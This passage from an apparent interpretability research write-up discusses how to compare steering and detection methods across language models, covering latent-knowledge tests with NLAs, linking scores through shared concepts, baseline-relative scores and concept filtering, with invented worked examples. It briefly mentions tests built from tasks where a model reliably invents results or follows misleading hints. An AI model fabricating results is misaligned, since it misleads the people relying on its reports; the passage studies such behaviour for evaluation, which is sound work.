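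The six concepts probably aren't representative of concepts in general. Four are kinds of things or places, two concern dates, and none concerns emotion, grammar or a state of the model. Testing four models doesn't make up for this, because a result that holds for these six concepts on every model may still not hold for other concepts. Each score is also the best from up to five region sizes, which slightly favours methods with that setting over prompting and single directions. Scores were fairly stable across sizes on Gemma-3-1B, so this bias is probably small there.

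### When the model can read the answer itself

A test can also become meaningless on a stronger model. In the latent-knowledge test by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B judged facts such as an author's native language better from an NLA's descriptions than from the text itself.

They then gave the texts to Claude Opus 4.8, which was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, so these facts don't count as hidden knowledge for Opus. An NLA for Opus might correctly describe a writer as a native speaker of Korean, but an auditor could have learned that by asking Opus. This NLA could also show a smaller gain over the text than Qwen's, even if it reads activations at least as well. Opus was less good at judging a blogger's age, perhaps because the posts contain little information about it.

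Bazzani and Mossing recommend first checking whether the new model can state the attribute, and choosing other attributes if it can. Changing the attributes keeps the purpose of the test but changes its items, so scores from the two models are no longer directly comparable.

The other tests have a similar problem. The test on misleading hints uses only questions that the model answers wrongly when it sees the hint, and only if its answers are consistent in at least four of five attempts. The test on fabrication uses only tasks in which the model reliably invents a result. A more capable or more honest model would leave fewer items to test on, and probably different ones.

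### Linking through shared concepts

Examiners have long dealt with a similar problem when two groups of students take different versions of an exam. In a method called linking, they include some of the same questions in both versions. The shared questions show how the groups differ, and examiners can then estimate how much of the remaining difference in scores comes from the difficulty of the other questions.

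Suppose a researcher tests one steering method on models A and B. Twenty concepts are common to both tests, and each model has another 40 of its own. The scores, out of 2, are invented:

| Concepts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 shared | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 40 for A only | 0.90 | not tested |
| 40 for B only | not tested | 0.55 |
| Mean of the 60 tested | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The plain averages suggest that the method works better on A, by 0.20. On the shared concepts it works better on B, by 0.10. A's average is higher because its own concepts are easier. If the difference of 0.10 holds everywhere, B would score 1.00 on A's concepts, and A would score 0.45 on B's. The averages over all 100 concepts then become

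(20 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.45) / 100 = 0.66 for A
(20 × 0.70 + 40 × 1.00 + 40 × 0.55) / 100 = 0.76 for B

The gap is still 0.10 and is measured only on the 20 shared concepts, so the 80 unshared concepts don't make the comparison more precise. If the differences between the models have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the shared concepts, the 95% margin of error is ±0.14, so the method might work equally well on both. The unshared concepts are useful for comparing methods within each model, but a researcher who mainly wants to compare models should make the shared core as large as possible.

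Linking assumes that each concept is about equally hard in both models, apart from a general shift. A researcher can check this on the shared core. If B leads by about 0.10 on nearly every concept, the assumption is reasonable. If B leads by 0.50 on half of them and trails by 0.30 on the rest, the average lead is still 0.10, but it is a poor guide to the difference on any other concept. The estimate is also meaningless for a concept that one of the models lacks. Near the top of the scale, adding a constant can give an impossible score, such as an AUROC of 1.05, so examiners usually work with log-odds instead.

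The shared core should include several families of concepts, and both models need the same texts, instructions and judge. Sharing a concept label isn't enough if each model writes its own negative examples, as in AxBench.

### Scores relative to a baseline

Another remedy is to report how far a method is ahead of or behind a simple baseline on the same model and concepts. Anything that affects both equally, such as an easy list, then cancels out. But the conclusion depends on the baseline. This is ReFT-r1's steering lead in AxBench over two of them:

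| Baseline | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −0.065 | −0.222 | −0.445 | −0.671 |
| Difference in means | 0.336 | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.243 |

ReFT-r1 seems to get much worse on the larger model when it is compared with prompting, but its lead over difference in means shrinks only a little. Prompting is the right baseline for someone who wants to control a model's output, because it is the obvious alternative. Difference in means is a better baseline for testing how well a method finds directions in the activations, since it uses the same layer and its score doesn't rise just because the model follows instructions better. A probe is the natural equivalent for detection.

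Wu and colleagues also report how often each method beats the SAE on the same concept. Prompting does so on 90.0% to 91.5% of concepts on the smaller model and 97.6% to 99.1% on the larger. A win rate is less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but it ignores the size of each win and can barely rise once it is near 100%. The SAE is also an awkward baseline because its size and training change with the model. Researchers should publish the original scores alongside any relative scores, since a method's relative score can improve when the baseline gets worse.

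### Filtering and reporting by family

It seems fair to test each model only on concepts that it represents, since no method can find one that isn't there. But weaker models usually retain the most familiar concepts, which are often the easiest to detect. In this invented example, the method works equally well on both models wherever both have the concept:

| Concepts | Small model | Large model |
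|---|---|---|
| 40 familiar | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 less familiar | absent | 0.70 |
| 20 obscure | absent | absent |
| Mean after filtering | 0.90 | 0.80 |

After filtering, the method appears to work better on the small model. Comparing the models only on the 40 concepts that remain for both removes this bias, but the result then applies only to familiar concepts. Adding a weaker model can shrink the set further.

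The prediction results in *MAxBench* show that keeping only the concepts each model predicts well can leave few for comparing models. Suppose a concept passes for a model if the model ranks the start of the right word first in at least 70% of sentences. All six concepts would pass for Gemma-3-27B, all but plants for Qwen, and all but animals for Llama. Only countries and years would pass for Gemma-3-1B, so a comparison of all four models would rest on two concepts. If the start of the right word only had to be among the model's top five guesses in 70% of sentences, the only failure would be plants on Gemma-3-1B, at 66.8%.

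The choice of filter can also favour one kind of method. If researchers keep only concepts that a linear probe detects, they remove those the model represents in more complicated ways, and linear methods will look better than they are. Checking whether the model can use the concept in its answers avoids this, though it may miss concepts that the model represents but that don't show up in its answers. Researchers who filter should report how many concepts remain for each model, and give scores both for each model's own set and for the concepts common to all models.

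Reporting scores separately for each family of concepts requires no further runs. It would show, for example, whether a larger model's advantage comes from facts or from emotions. Researchers can also weight the families equally for every model, so that a different mix of families doesn't change the average. But this doesn't correct for one model being tested on harder concepts than another within the same family, and the family averages will be noisy if each family has only a few concepts. Separate reporting therefore works best with a shared core that contains several concepts from every family.
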